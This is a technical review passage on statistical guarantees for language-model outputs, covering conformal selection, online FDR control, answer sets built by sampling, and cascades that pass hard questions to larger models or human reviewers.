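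For the X-ray reports, Gui and colleagues trained a small model on 43,300 images and used a program to check each draft for 14 findings. A draft counted as right if at least 12 of the 14 matched the radiologist's report. The FDR again stayed close to the target, but power was lower than for question answering, which they attribute to a harder task and limited training data. In one draft that the system withheld, the model described a substantially enlarged heart where the radiologist had seen one of normal size.

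A draft can pass with two wrong findings, so an FDR of 5% does not mean that 95% of the released reports are free of errors. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the checking program can disagree with human assessment, and they suggest using human labels.

Large batches need large calibration sets. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can release k answers only if

k ≥ m / (α × (n + 1))

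Conformal Alignment's main split leaves 30 of 100 reference questions for calibration. With a batch of 500 and a 5% target, the system must then release at least 323 answers or none. With 2,000 reference questions, 600 of them for calibration, the minimum falls to 17. A developer can calculate this minimum before grading any answers.

### Few releases compared with a fixed threshold

Empty batches count as zero in the FDR, so the average share of wrong answers in the other batches is

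FDR / P( the system releases at least one answer )

If the FDR is 10% and the system releases answers from only half of all batches, the share of released answers that are wrong averages 20% in those batches. A developer should therefore check how often the system releases nothing. This share also varies widely when the system releases few answers, and with one release it is either 0% or 100%.

A fixed threshold has the advantage of treating equally confident answers alike. Conformal selection might send a draft to a doctor on Monday but send an equally confident one to a radiologist on Tuesday because Tuesday's other drafts were worse. That may be hard to explain to users, although it does not affect the guarantee.

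Gui and colleagues argue that conformal selection is less conservative than methods such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's, which divide the failure probability among several thresholds. Avoiding this division does allow more answers to be released, but some of the increase comes from limiting the error rate only on average over calibration sets, rather than for nearly every set. Conformal selection is most attractive for large batches from which the system regularly releases many answers. For batches that are small or often yield no answers, a fixed threshold with a high-probability guarantee gives users more information about the answers they receive.

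### Answers that arrive one at a time

Running the procedure again after each new question can make it withdraw an answer that a user has already seen. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with α = 10%. The first answer has a p-value of 0.1, so the system releases it. The second has a p-value of 0.2. The limits for a batch of two are 0.05 and 0.1, so neither answer qualifies and the procedure would withdraw the first.

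Liu and colleagues' method prevents this by giving each question a fixed weight γ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. After each arrival, it finds the largest k for which at least k answers have p-values of at most k × α × γ, using each question's own γ, and releases the answers within that limit. New arrivals can raise k but never lower it, so a released answer stays released and a withheld one can still qualify later. They prove that the FDR is at most α after every question if the data are independent or satisfy a form of exchangeability.

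Experiments tested the method on TriviaQA and CoQA with Llama-2-13B-chat, using 400 graded answers to train the predictor, 400 for calibration and 200 as the incoming stream. On TriviaQA, the average share of wrong answers was below every target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions.

The weights limit how long such a stream can run. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues start at 0.01 and reduce the weight by 1% with each question. With a 10% target, the first answer needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to qualify alone, which takes at least 999 calibration answers with the formula above. By the thousandth question, the system would need more than 20,000 calibration answers, even if all the earlier answers had qualified. Random tie-breaking, which Liu and colleagues use, permits smaller p-values, but the p-value limits still shrink. A developer with a long stream would have to choose weights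 that fall more slowly, which makes early releases harder.

Many deployed systems eventually learn whether an answer was right, for example when a user reports a mistake. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, use this information to release more answers. Their method sets a limit on each question's p-value and immediately decides whether to release the answer. The total of these limits must stay at or below α times the number of releases (or α, if there are none yet). When feedback shows that an answer was right, the method subtracts its limit from the total, which leaves room for later questions.

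Suppose α is 10% and the system has given ten questions a limit of 1% each and released two answers. It has used 10% of a 20% budget, in percentage points. If users confirm that both released answers were right, the amount used falls to 8%. If experts also grade the withheld answers and find that seven of all ten answers were right, it falls to 3%, which leaves 17% for later questions.

For the version based on conformal p-values, Lu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of wrong releases divided by the expected number of releases, with the latter counted as at least one. Over a long stream with many releases, this ratio is close to the selective error rate pooled over calibration sets. Screening a language model's output in real time is one of the paper's motivating applications.

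### Getting more from the graded answers

Conformal Alignment uses some graded answers only for training and the rest only for calibration. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, show how some of them can serve both purposes. Their method, adaptive conformal selection, starts with the calibration and new answers in one list and removes them one by one, from least to most promising. After each removal, it estimates the share of wrong answers among the new ones that remain:

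estimated share = m/(n + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers remaining) / (new answers remaining)

The method stops when the estimate is at most α and releases the new answers still on the list. With a fixed order, this gives the same result as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. But once the method has removed a calibration answer, it no longer needs that answer's grade for the estimate, so it can use the grade to retrain the predictor and reorder the remaining answers. The FDR stays at or below α because strict rules limit which information the method can use to choose the order.

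The experiments covered TriviaQA, CoQA and X-ray reports, with batches of 1,000 and a 10% target. The method controlled the FDR and released more of the right answers than ordinary conformal selection. The gain was largest with only 100 graded answers and a predictor that needs a lot of data. Part of that gain may reflect a weak comparison, because both methods began with 10% of the graded answers for training the predictor, while the earlier Conformal Alignment experiments had favoured 30% to 50%.

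Another version has experts grade the new answers that the method removes and adds these grades to the training data. This increased power again, especially when few graded answers were available at the start. However, the system cannot release the remaining answers until the experts finish, which makes this version much less useful if users need answers quickly.

*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) drops conformal p-values. It controls the FDR with a selection rule whose power approaches the best possible as the data grows.

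### Several criteria and a changed mix of questions

An operator may want answers that are both correct and complete, or reports that pass several medical checks. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) extends the finite-sample FDR guarantee to multidimensional outcomes and lists certifying language-model outputs as a possible use. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) also addresses selection under several conditions, mainly for numerical outcomes. For text with pass-or-fail grades, a developer can often avoid these methods by marking an answer right only if it meets every criterion. Conformal Alignment then applies unchanged, although fewer answers will count as right.

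The mix of questions can also change between calibration and use. Under covariate shift, some kinds of question become more common, but the chance of a right answer to any given question stays the same. Suppose billing questions made up 20% of a help desk's calibration set but make up 40% of its new questions. Weighted conformal p-values give each billing question in the calibration set a weight of 2 and each other question a weight of 0.75, so that the weighted set resembles the new batch.

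The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not always control the FDR with these weighted p-values. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs a case with 80 calibration points, eight new ones and a 10% target in which the FDR is 11.4%. The excess is small, but it disproves a general guarantee. Weighted conformalized selection, a different procedure by Jin and Candès, has exact finite-sample control, and *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) proves the same guarantee for another weighted method. Both methods rely on weights that describe how the mix of questions has changed. A help desk can count its billing questions, but changes in the wording or difficulty of free-form questions are much harder to express as a weight.

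## Returning a set of answers instead of one

When a model is uncertain between several answers, a system can return all of them as a small set instead of abstaining. The guarantee then limits the set miss rate, the probability that the set contains no correct answer.

For classification, conformal prediction builds such sets by checking every possible label and keeping those whose scores meet a calibrated cut-off. An image classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 checks per image. Free text has far too many candidates to check this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers, and many of them are different wordings of the same answer.

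A system can draw samples from the model instead. If each sample were right with a known probability p, independently of the others, all k samples would be wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Keeping this at or below α requires

k ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

At α = 10%, that means seven samples if p is 30% and 45 if p is 5%. In practice, p is unknown and differs between questions, so the developer has to calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling.

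### Conformal Language Modeling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one sample at a time:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality is below a quality floor.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set, as measured against a similarity limit.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Stop if the set's confidence has reached a stopping threshold. If not, draw again, up to a budget of 20 samples.

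An answer's quality is its likelihood, corrected for length, and similarity is the ROUGE-L score between two answers. Quach and colleagues tried several measures of the set's confidence, including the number of samples drawn so far, the highest quality in the set (Max) and the sum of the qualities (Sum). If the qualities were exact probabilities, Sum would be the total probability the model gives to the answers in the set, but the length correction means Sum can exceed 1.

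In this invented trace, a model answers the question "Who composed the opera *Rusalka*?" The quality floor is 0.05, the similarity limit is 0.5, and the sampler stops when the sum reaches 0.80.

| Sample | Answer | Quality | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smetana | 0.30 | Add | 0.30 |
| 2 | Bedřich Smetana | 0.22 | Reject: similarity 0.67 to sample 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Antonín Dvořák | 0.35 | Add | 0.65 |
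| 4 | Smetana | 0.30 | Reject: repeats sample 1 | 0.65 |
| 5 | The opera house | 0.01 | Reject: quality too low | 0.65 |
| 6 | Leoš Janáček | 0.18 | Add and stop | 0.83 |

The system returns three composers, including the correct one, Dvořák. Dvořák first appeared in the third sample, so the last three samples were unnecessary, but the system could not detect this. Under the Max rule with a stopping threshold of 0.25, it would have stopped after the first sample and returned only Smetana, which is wrong.

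### Calibrating three thresholds together

The developer cannot tune the three thresholds separately because they affect one another. If the quality floor in the trace were 0.20, the sampler would reject Janáček, the sum would stay at 0.65, and sampling would continue. A stricter floor can therefore lead to more samples and a different set.

Quach and colleagues use *Learn then Test* and treat each combination of the three values as one hypothesis. For each combination, the developer runs the sampler on the calibration questions and computes the binomial p-value from the number of sets without a correct answer.

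With 100 possible values for each threshold, there are a million combinations. At δ = 5%, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most five in a hundred million. Quach and colleagues instead use part of the calibration data to discard combinations that are worse than another in every respect and to sort the rest from most to least likely to meet the target. They then test them in that order on the remaining data, using fixed-sequence testing.

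Among the combinations that pass, the developer chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty gives equal weight to the average set size and the share of samples drawn after the first correct one, which was three out of six in the trace. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the chosen combination has a set miss rate of at most α. As with single answers, an overly strict grader does not invalidate this guarantee.

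The developer can draw 20 answers to each calibration question once, then apply the rule to those same answers for every combination. However, 2,000 questions would produce 40,000 answers to grade, which is rarely practical without an automatic grader.

### Results on three tasks

The experiments used a failure probability of 5% and 100 random splits of the data for each task.

| Task | Model | An output counts as right if |
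|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer |
| News summaries | T5-XL, fine-tuned | Its ROUGE-L score against the references is at least 0.35 |
| Chest X-ray reports | Small image-to-text model | All 14 medical labels match the radiologist's report |

The average set miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, averaged over the attainable targets, the Max and Sum rules produced sets less than half the size of those from a baseline that draws a fixed number of samples and keeps them all. Most of that reduction seems to come from removing repeats, because the baseline's sets were similar in size to the others once it also rejected repeats. The Max rule's main advantage was wasting fewer samples. For longer texts, where exact repeats are rare, the baseline's sets were about as small as the others.

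The printed examples show what a user would receive. For one X-ray, the sampler stopped after three reports, and only the third was correct according to the grader. Quach and colleagues note that this report places scarring in the wrong lung, which the grader cannot detect because its labels do not distinguish left from right. For another X-ray, the sampler stopped after five reports, all of them wrong. These examples used a loose target that allowed up to 70% of sets to contain no correct report.

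In a third example, the sampler drew 19 summaries of a news story about a boat that drifted from Japan to Oregon, and kept eight. Of those eight, the grader accepted only the last, though it means almost the same as the first. A more accurate grader would have let the developer calibrate a rule that stops much earlier. The example doesn't quite follow the published rule, since the printed quality scores pass the stopping threshold at the seventh sample.

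The definition of a right answer matters even more in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025). They applied the method to spatial puzzles that Llama-3.1-8B translated into logic programs, and counted a program as acceptable if it had no syntax errors. The guarantee therefore does not cover whether the program solves the puzzle. Accuracy on one-step puzzles was 80%, compared with 45% for a single program without the method, though some of that gain may come from having several attempts. Accuracy was close to zero on puzzles with 15 steps, where even the limited guarantee did not apply because the calibration puzzles had at most five steps.

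### Questions that no sample answers

More samples help only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose that each sample has a 50% chance of being right on 80% of questions, a 2% chance on another 10%, and no chance on the remaining 10%. Twenty samples per question will include a right answer for nearly all questions in the first group but only a third of those in the second, so the miss rate across all questions is 16.7%. With 100 samples, the miss rate falls to 11.3%, but no number of samples can bring it below 10%.

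The attainable targets therefore lie between the error rate of a single sample and the miss rate at the full budget. If the target is looser than this range, the system can return the first sample. If it is stricter, no combination of thresholds can meet it, and the procedure of Quach and colleagues will most likely certify none, leaving the system without a valid setting even for easy questions.

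A strict grader raises the lower limit, because it makes some questions look impossible although the model knows the answer.

### SAFER

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025; ICLR 2026) works in two steps. It first draws enough samples, then removes the doubtful ones. Each step has its own target, α₁ for sampling and α₂ for filtering.

The first step chooses one sampling budget for all questions, up to a cap such as 20:

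1. Draw answers to each calibration question up to the cap and grade them.
2. For each budget s, count the questions with no right answer among the first s samples.
3. Turn the count into an exact binomial upper limit on the true miss rate, with failure probability δ.
4. Use the smallest budget whose limit is at most α₁. If even the cap fails, abstain.

With 1,000 calibration questions and α₁ = δ = 5%, a budget passes if it has at most 38 misses. The developer can try many budgets without correcting for multiple tests because a larger budget never has more misses. An unsafe budget can therefore pass only if the largest unsafe one does, which happens with probability at most δ.

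The abstention in step 4 applies to the whole task. From it, the developer learns that the target is out of reach, but not which questions the model cannot answer. The deployed system cannot detect whether the samples for a new question include a right answer, so it still returns sets in which every answer is wrong for hard questions.

The second step uses only the calibration questions that have a right answer within the budget. The filter removes answers that the model gives a low likelihood. Wang and colleagues set its cut-off with conformal risk control, which applies because a looser cut-off never removes more answers. If 962 calibration questions have a right answer and α₂ is 10%, the filter may remove every right answer from at most 95 of them.

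A set misses if sampling finds no right answer or if the filter removes all the right ones. With α₁ = 5% and α₂ = 10%, at least 95% of questions have a right answer among the samples, and at least 90% of those keep one. The combined limit is

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) = α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂ = 14.5%

Wang and colleagues claim that this limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. Their proof doesn't support that, because the filter's rule controls its loss only on average. The proof also treats the budget as fixed, although the developer chose it using the same questions. A developer could get the stronger guarantee by setting the filter with an exact binomial test on a separate set of questions and splitting δ between the two steps.

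The main experiments tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used half of each dataset for calibration, which was 1,000 questions each for TriviaQA and CoQA. An answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6.

| Dataset | α₁ | α₂ | Combined limit | Measured set miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 12.5% to 13.8% |
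| CoQA | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 27.4% to 31.5% |

These averages are below the limits, but results vary between calibrations. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average was 13.2% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about one split in five would be above 14.5%, whereas δ allows one in twenty. Part of that spread comes from the random choice of test questions.

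With the same model on TriviaQA and α₂ = 10%, the filter reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. SAFER has no rule against repeats, so these sets may include duplicates. Wang and colleagues report filtering results for three alternative graders on TriviaQA only at a sampling target of 50%, so it is unclear how large the sets would be under stricter grading.

The sampling target is looser for CoQA because the models could not meet a stricter one. Qwen2.5-7B gave no right answer to 37.2% of CoQA questions with one sample and to 22.3% with 19, and further samples barely helped, so a 20% target was unachievable. TRON, an earlier method that did not account for questions with no right answer among the samples when setting its budget, had a miss rate above 6% on TriviaQA with a target of 3%.

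The filter also depends on a good confidence signal. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were not available to the method, so Wang and colleagues ranked its answers by how often they occurred among the samples. The measured miss rate on CoQA stayed at 22.9% for every filtering target from 5% to 20%, which suggests that the filter removed little or nothing. Frequencies take only a few distinct values, so a slightly stricter cut-off might have removed too many answers at once.

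### Picking one answer from the set

The main objection to returning a set is that most users need one answer. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee "does not tell us much about individual responses". Suppose 85.5% of sets contain a right answer, and each set has five answers, at most one of them right. A user who picks one at random will be right only about 17% of the time.

Picking the answer with the highest confidence is usually better, but then the set adds little to what the model could have provided alone. It can also fail, as in an example from Quach and colleagues where two summaries describe a hormone treatment for cancer, and the acceptable one has a quality score of 0.51 while the unacceptable one has 0.91.

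Human review resolves the objection when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A radiologist can compare three draft reports with the X-ray, and a programmer can run three candidate programs. But someone who asked a trivia question because they did not know the answer cannot check the candidates this way. Wang and colleagues cite work by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets improved people's decisions, and a later paper in which the same team found that the sets could affect groups of people unequally.

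Filtering leaves fewer answers to check, but each removal risks losing the right one, and none of the remaining answers is individually guaranteed to be correct. For long texts, Quach and colleagues offer a stronger filter that splits every output in the set into sentences and highlights only those with high confidence. A separate calibration limits how often the highlighted sentences include a mistake. In the boat example, the method highlighted the main event, a boat from the 2011 tsunami found off Oregon, but not the minor details. Quach and colleagues did not test this method on TriviaQA, where an answer is usually too short to split.

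A third reply is to abstain unless the set contains exactly one distinct answer. The set guarantee does not carry over to these single answers. If at most 10% of sets miss and 30% of sets have a single answer, all the misses could be among that 30%, so the selective error rate could be as high as 10/30, or 33%. The concern is realistic because confident mistakes produce small sets. If the model in the trace had given Smetana a quality of 0.85, the sampler would have stopped at once and returned a set containing only that wrong answer.

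The developer can fix this by certifying the single answers directly. Suppose the thresholds are already fixed and separate calibration data yield 300 single-answer sets, 12 of them wrong. With δ = 10%, the exact binomial upper limit on the selective error rate is 5.9%. The guarantee now covers the answer the user sees, but the system has become an ordinary abstention rule that uses the set only as a confidence signal.

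### Sampling from the reliable answers

Another way to get a single output is to change the distribution the system samples it from. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for long answers, as an alternative to deleting doubtful claims after the model has written them. Deleting claims can leave gaps in a biography or remove a crucial step from a mathematical solution.

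Their system draws 20 complete responses, and a second model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. A response's overall score is the product of its claim scores. The system discards responses below a threshold and picks at random from the rest, with "I don't know" as an extra option. In the experiments, this option has a weight of 10% and each of the 20 responses has a weight of 4.5%. If six responses remain, their combined weight is 27%, so the system abstains with probability 10/(10 + 27), or about 27%. If none remain, it always abstains.

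If two of the six survivors contain a false claim, the chance of returning one of those two is 9/37, or 24%. A stricter threshold that removes one of the correct responses raises this to 28%, so the error is not monotone. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace each calibration question's error at a given threshold with its highest error at that threshold or any stricter one. This new error never increases as the threshold gets stricter, so they can apply conformal risk control.

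The guarantee limits the joint error rate, which counts abstentions as having no error, and it holds only on average over calibration sets. It covers the procedure described here with a finite number of samples, but extends to the ideal version, which would draw from all the responses the model could write, only as the number of samples grows without limit.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. When the user required at least 60% of outputs to be free of false claims, the method produced complete, correct mathematics solutions more often than deleting claims did. Under strict targets, a language-model judge also rated the biographies it returned as more complete and helpful. But when the judge also rated abstentions, deleting claims scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above no biography.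 The biographies that the new method returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely free of false claims than those produced by deleting claims.

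## Passing hard questions to a larger model or a person

A cascade tries more than one model before the system abstains. A small model, which needs less compute, answers if its confidence reaches a first threshold. Otherwise, the question goes to a large model, which answers if its confidence reaches a second threshold. If neither model answers, the system passes the question to a person or returns "I don't know".

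The table shows an invented cascade.

| Who answers | Share of all questions | Error rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Large model | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Both models together | 80% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Person | 20% | not certified | not certified |

The automated part has 80% coverage and a selective error rate of 4.4/80, or 5.5%. Joint error rates add up across stages, while the overall selective error rate is the average of the stages' selective error rates, weighted by how many questions each stage answers.

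Many systems route questions without certifying an error rate. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a gate that passes individual steps of a task from a small model to a cloud model, and notes that good average calibration does not bound the probability of misrouting.

### Calibrating the second threshold

The large model receives only the questions that the small model passes to it, and these are usually harder than average. Suppose the large model is confident on 700 of 1,000 calibration questions. The small model answers 500 of those, of which the large model would get 10 wrong. The large model answers the other 200 and gets 20 wrong. Its error rate is 4.3% over all 700 questions but 10% on the 200 that it answers in the cascade. A developer who calibrated it on all questions would badly underestimate its error rate in the cascade.

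In the LEC experiments on CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues calibrated each model's threshold separately to the same target, but the combined system did not reliably meet it.

In a valid procedure, the developer sets the small model's threshold, removes the calibration questions that the small model answers, and calibrates the large model's threshold on the rest. If the small model's threshold changes, the large model receives a different mix of questions, so the developer has to calibrate the large model's threshold again.

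Calibration can fail at each stage, and the failure probabilities add up. If each of two stages has at most a 5% chance of a true error rate above α, the chance that at least one does is at most 10%, even if the failures are related. If neither does, the weighted average of their error rates is also at or below α. Splitting δ = 10% this way raises the minimum sample for a 10% target error rate from 22 error-free answers to 29 per stage. If the large model answers a fifth of all questions, the developer needs about 145 graded questions to get 29 answers from it.

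### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; ICLR 2025) applies this stage-by-stage method to language-model judges, which decide which of two responses is better. A verdict counts as right if it matches the human preference, or the majority preference when there are several annotators. The cascade runs from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo and abstains if none is confident enough. All three models are far behind current ones.

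The confidence signal, Simulated Annotators, comes from prompting a judge several times, typically five, with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator each time. It is the probability of the more likely verdict after averaging the judge's probabilities over the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, this raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64, using the probability from a single prompt, to 0.72. Imitating real annotators explains only part of the gain, because examples with random verdicts gave 0.71. On a set of summaries, random verdicts gave almost no improvement in AUROC, but real ones raised it from 0.73 to 0.76.

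Each judge's threshold comes from fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound. The test uses only the calibration items that earlier judges passed along, and each of the three judges gets a third of δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, at least a share 1 − α of the returned verdicts agree with people. The proof treats the earlier thresholds as fixed, although they come from the same calibration set. A developer could close this gap with separate calibration data for each judge.

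The experiments used about 400 to 500 calibration items, a δ of 10% and 1,000 random splits.

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 44% |
| Chat responses (ChatArena) | 85% | 63% | 91% | 18% |
| Chat responses (Auto-J) | 80% | 43% | 90% | 29% |

When GPT-4 judged every item, it agreed with people on about 78% of ChatArena items and 63% of Auto-J items, so reaching these targets required abstention. The statistical margin also mattered. On the summaries, Jung and colleagues tried a simpler rule without it, which used GPT-4 alone and took the loosest threshold whose measured disagreement was below α. This rule had 58% coverage, slightly more than the cascade, but met the target in only 48% of splits.

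### Certifying the stages together

Certifying every stage at α is stricter than necessary if the user cares only about the system's overall error rate. Suppose the target is 7% and 1,000 calibration questions give the results in the first table. The large model gets 20 of its 200 answers wrong, so its threshold fails when each stage is certified separately, and the developer has to make it stricter. But the two models together have 44 wrong answers among 800. With δ = 10%, the exact binomial upper limit is 6.7%, so this pair of thresholds passes if the developer chose it in advance. The small model's error rate is 3 points below the target on 60% of the questions, which leaves 1.8 percentage points of slack, and the large model's is 3 points above the target on 20%, which uses 0.6.

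The joint certificate is less informative about hard questions. A user who mostly asks questions that the small model forwards will see an error rate near 10%. If that matters, the developer should certify each stage separately.

LEC has a joint version for two models. It adds up the scores of all answers that either model returns, looks for pairs of thresholds at which the total is −1 or lower, and chooses the pair that lets the system answer the most questions. Wang and colleagues claim that the system's average selective error rate is then at most α. The proof uses the same argument as for one model, so it has the same flaw that Wang and colleagues later found in LEC's search.

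The table shows how many correct answers the models returned on CommonsenseQA.

| Target | Qwen2.5-3B alone | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Qwen first, then Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 965 | 1,579 | 1,610 |
| 10% | 2,569 | 2,357 | 2,663 |
| 20% | 3,540 | 3,238 | 3,686 |

At a 5% target, routing returned two thirds more correct answers than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model alone, but only 2% more than Llama alone. Across six targets from 5% to 30%, the gain over the better model was between 1% and 4%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, the gain was at most 3%.

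At the 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 17% of questions, so the remaining 83% went through both models. If compute is proportional to model size, the cascade uses about 3 + 0.83 × 8 ≈ 9.6 units per question, compared with 8 for sending everything to Llama. The cascade answered slightly more questions than Llama alone but probably used more compute.

### BalanceRAG

A joint search has many more candidates to test, which makes a Bonferroni correction very strict. Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, reduce this penalty with sequential graphical testing. Their cascade uses one model twice. The model first answers from memory, then tries again with retrieved documents if its confidence is too low, and abstains if it is still uncertain. The developer calibrates the two thresholds as follows:

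1. Use 40% of the calibration set to choose a starting pair of thresholds that looks safe.
2. On the remaining data, apply the exact binomial test to the starting pair at the full level δ, counting all the system's returned answers.
3. If a pair passes, divide its share of δ between the two neighbouring pairs that loosen one threshold by one step, and test those.
4. Use the certified pair that answers the most questions.

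With δ = 10%, the first two neighbours get 5% each. If both pass, the next three pairs get 3.3% each. If the questions are independent, the selective error rate of the whole system is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table shows the average number of correct answers returned with Llama-3.2-3B. A dash means that the method found no certified threshold.

| Questions | Target | Memory only | Always retrieve | Stages certified separately | BalanceRAG |
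|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11% | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| TriviaQA | 15% | 1,371 | 1,876 | 1,917 | 2,073 |
| SQuAD v2 | 11% | – | 1,546 | – | 1,484 |
| SQuAD v2 | 15% | 137 | 1,755 | 1,744 | 1,745 |
| Natural Questions | 19% | 134 | 615 | 590 | 615 |

On TriviaQA, joint certification returned 60% more correct answers than separate certification at the 11% target and 8% more at the 15% target. On the other two datasets, the model rarely answered correctly from memory, and always retrieving worked at least as well. The dash for separate certification on SQuAD v2 understates how well that method can do, because a developer who can't certify the memory stage can skip it and send every question to retrieval.

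Jia and colleagues also extend the certificate to the share of questions sent to retrieval, so that both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. But the reported figures seem to count only the questions that the system answered using retrieval. With a 20% cap on TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 53% of questions from memory. The other 47% must have gone to retrieval, although the system returned retrieval-based answers to only 13%. A developer who wants to limit retrieval use should count every question that the first stage passes on.

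### Error budgets for each stage

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use the fact that the stages' joint error rates add up to the cascade's total error rate. The developer divides the total error budget α among the stages, for example 3% and 2% when α is 5%. After fixing the budgets and thresholds, the developer tests each stage by running the whole cascade on a separate set of n questions and counting the wrong answers, m, that the stage returns. The stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most its budget. If any stage fails, the system uses a fallback policy.

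Under exchangeability, the joint error rate is at most α on average over the certification sets and new questions. This holds even if the stages' errors are correlated. Because the method bounds an average, there is no failure probability δ to split between the stages.

The guarantee does not cover every answer a user might see. When no stage accepts an answer, the cascade still returns the most confident one, but Sun and colleagues count any mistake in it as zero. They also count mistakes made under the fallback policy as zero.

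A cascade can also fail certification under fixed budgets when its total is well within the limit. On GSM8K with α = 25%, the three stages' statistics added up to 18.2%, but certification failed because the third stage's statistic of 3.12% exceeded its budget of 3.07%.

The main experiments allowed an error rate of up to 45%. The smallest model was wrong on only 25% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, so it would have met the limit there by answering everything. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was more accurate than the certified cascade and cost less. On GSM8K, the middle model solved 87% of problems and the cascade solved 75%. A developer should make this comparison before building a cascade.

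### What the confidence signal costs

Suppose a call to the large model costs as much as ten calls to the small one. If the small model answers 60% of questions after one call, the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units, half the cost of sending everything to the large model. If its confidence signal needs ten calls, the average cost is 10 + 4 = 14 units, and the savings are gone. In general, with k small-model calls per question, a share p answered by the small model and a price ratio r, the cascade is cheaper only if

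k < p × r

In this example, the small model can make at most five calls per question.

Jung and colleagues measured the effect on ChatArena at an 85% agreement target. Cost is relative to one GPT-4 call per item.

| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The cascade was cheaper than a single GPT-4 call only when it used one simulated annotator. Using five added two percentage points of coverage but made the cascade more than four times as expensive. The paper's claimed 40% saving is relative to GPT-4 prompted the same number of times. That comparison is reasonable if GPT-4 would need repeated prompts to estimate its own confidence, but not if the alternative is to call it once and accept its verdict.

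Abstentions are also expensive because all three judges have already evaluated those items. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost about 1.08 GPT-4 calls per returned verdict. At an easier target of 80%, it returned verdicts on 78% of items and cost 0.22 GPT-4 calls per item. Replacing GPT-4 with another cheap judge lowered the cost to 0.13 and coverage to 68%.

In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), each model builds a calibrated set of possible answers, and the system accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set. Otherwise, by default, it passes the question on. As with other answer sets, limiting how often the sets miss the right answer does not by itself limit the error rate among single-answer sets. Sun and colleagues tested a three-model version on 300 MMLU questions with 16 samples per stage. It used the equivalent of 34.6 calls to the smallest model per question. A single call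 to the largest model was equivalent to 4.8 of those calls and gave more right answers (88% compared with 85%).

BalanceRAG's reported token and memory use excludes computing the confidence signals. The default signal, semantic entropy, requires repeated sampling, so a full system may not achieve the reported reductions.

### Mistakes that the models share

A second model helps most when it can answer questions that the first cannot. Suppose the small model passes 400 of 1,000 questions to the large model, which would get 100 of the full 1,000 wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly, the large model would get 40 of the 400 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If all 100 were among the 400, the rate would be 25%. The certificate holds in both cases, but the system has to abstain more often when the error rate is 25%.

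Escalation also cannot correct mistakes that the small model makes confidently, because those questions never reach the large model. In the first table, these mistakes make up more than half of the wrong answers.

Kasa and Kasa (2026) note in *CopRoute* that models with shared training data or architecture tend to fail on the same questions. A weaker model with different knowledge can therefore be more useful than a second strong one. Their method adds models in order of how many questions each answers correctly that the earlier ones get wrong, and decides how many models to call for each question. A separate calibration step certifies the probability that every model called is wrong. This is a set miss rate, so the system still needs a way to choose among the models' answers.

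### When a person takes over

The certificate for the automated stages does not cover a human reviewer's answers. In the first table, 200 of 1,000 questions go to a reviewer. If the reviewer gets 10% of them wrong, that adds 20 wrong answers to the models' 44, and the error rate over all questions is 6.4%.

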